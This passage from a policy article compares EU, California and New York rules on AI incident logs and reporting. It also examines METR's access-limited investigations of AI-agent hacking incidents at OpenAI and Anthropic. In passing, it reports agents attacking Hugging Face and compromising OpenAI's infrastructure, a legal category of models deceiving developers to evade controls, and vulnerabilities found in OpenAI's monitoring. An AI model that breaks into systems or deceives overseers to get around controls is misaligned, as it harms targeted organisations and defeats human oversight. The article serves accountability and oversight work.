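The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on logs, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to record events that help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.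 Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer. Article 12 doesn't expressly require the full text of prompts or the model's reasoning, so a company could argue that a much less detailed log is enough.

Under Article 21, a provider must give authorities access to these logs on a reasoned request, if the logs are under its control. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but only 10 days for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It must then investigate without delay. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

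The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027. Even then, they are unlikely to apply to the airline's refund agent, because customer refunds are not among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Article 91 lets the European Commission request information it needs to check these developers' compliance, which could include transcripts.

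California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a report within 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A report needs only basic facts, including the date, why the event qualifies, and a short description, and neither law requires the developer to attach the transcripts.

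SB 53 also doesn't expressly give the emergency office power to demand transcripts, although the state's attorney general could seek them in an enforcement case. The law doesn't require an outside audit, but developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. The definition covers death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The only other type is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, where this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether it qualified would depend on how a regulator read that last clause. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman quoted in The Indian Express, said that reporting of such incidents "is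 still voluntary". He overlooks the California law, but his description is fair for many incidents that cause no injury. He supports two federal bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, the second of which would create a framework for independent oversight.

### METR's access at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies have no general legal duty to open their records to outside investigators, so investigators depend on agreements with them. METR has made one agreement with OpenAI and another with Anthropic about the companies' 2026 incidents.

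| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, in three visits between July 29 and August 16 | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| Records | Activity from June 26 to July 13, dates that OpenAI set | Wide-ranging, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | METR spoke with nine researchers in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
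| Published result | Report on August 26 | None listed by November 23 |

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations in July, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. It also excluded three topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

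The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could read the logs only in the company's offices, according to The Indian Express, so it mattered how fast OpenAI let them use its model for analysis. At 5 million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts come to 6.5 billion tokens. Making 12 passes through the full set, one for each kind of behaviour, would have taken more than 32 hours under the initial limit of 40 million tokens a minute and just over three hours under the final limit of 400 million.

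OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR stated at the top of its report that it had pointed out every redaction that was important to its conclusions, so readers can at least see where that evidence is missing. One marked redaction concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. OpenAI also limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others, so readers have to trust its interpretation of passages whose exact wording may matter.

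The Anthropic agreement allows much more time and a wider range of records. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as it considers necessary, although any extension needs both sides' consent. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on September 9, they ended on November 4. On November 23, METR's list of updates contained no report on the incidents. That is weak evidence that no report existed, because the list also omitted the August report on OpenAI.

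Anthropic has also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can check its analysis of that run without an agreement. This is a useful precedent, but a company could rarely publish its customers' conversations.

### The right to redact

On October 15, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, for risk assessments that METR will publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR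 may question in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, is in that tier.

How much the public learns depends on more than formal rights. Anthropic had the right to veto Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it redacted nothing. That METR review used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more sensitive material, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using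 AI to speed up its own development* points out that this assessment is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. Still, the assessment shows that wider access can add more to what investigators know than to what readers can check.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up their research. That argument is strong for training methods but much weaker for most of what an agent does during a break-in, so an incident report should need fewer redactions.

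### Should outside investigation be compulsory?

Critics of the OpenAI investigation object mainly to the company's control over it. OpenAI chose the investigators, set the dates and decided whether they could return. The Indian Express quotes Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, as saying that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important. He considers the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. His criticism is somewhat more credible because Redwood's chief scientist was one of the three investigators.

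Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, rejects trade secrets as a reason for limiting access. She argues that outsiders can inspect nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about intellectual property.

Investigators who depend on invitations may also soften their reports. METR acknowledges knowing that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and says this influenced its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions, and it took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of the company's models. Even so, an investigator with a legal right of access would not have to consider how a report might affect future invitations.

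The case for voluntary access is that OpenAI granted it quickly and then expanded it. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI nine days after the company linked its agents to the attack, while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way. OpenAI planned for two days on site but invited the investigators back twice, and gave them a much more complete set of transcripts for the third visit. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI calls the July collaboration an important precedent and says it will use the experience to better support future investigations.

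A public authority might not have acted as quickly. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise to analyse AI incidents in depth, and that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents. A badly designed duty could therefore worsen the records available to investigators, even as it gave them more power. It would not guarantee publication either, since an official investigator may also have to keep company secrets. Ezell and colleagues suggest partial releases of incident data or regular reports to oversight bodies.

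But the investigation depended on OpenAI's willingness to cooperate. If OpenAI had not invited the investigators back, they would have had to base their report on less than a third of the relevant activity. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, said that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, according to The Indian Express. A less willing company could refuse access or withhold the events that would embarrass it most.

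A law could combine compulsory access with the speed of a voluntary invitation. The company would preserve its records and let qualified investigators start at once, under a temporary agreement if necessary. For the most serious incidents, a public body would then decide whether the investigation covered enough questions and a wide enough range of dates, and could order the company to supply more.

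The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's view that, for a thorough investigation, investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. At OpenAI, METR had interviews and a large set of transcripts, but it could not run the main model or investigate its training.

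Any such law would also have to make companies keep transcripts long enough to cover incidents that are discovered late. With a six-month minimum, a company could legally delete a January transcript in July and have nothing to give an investigator who requested it in August.
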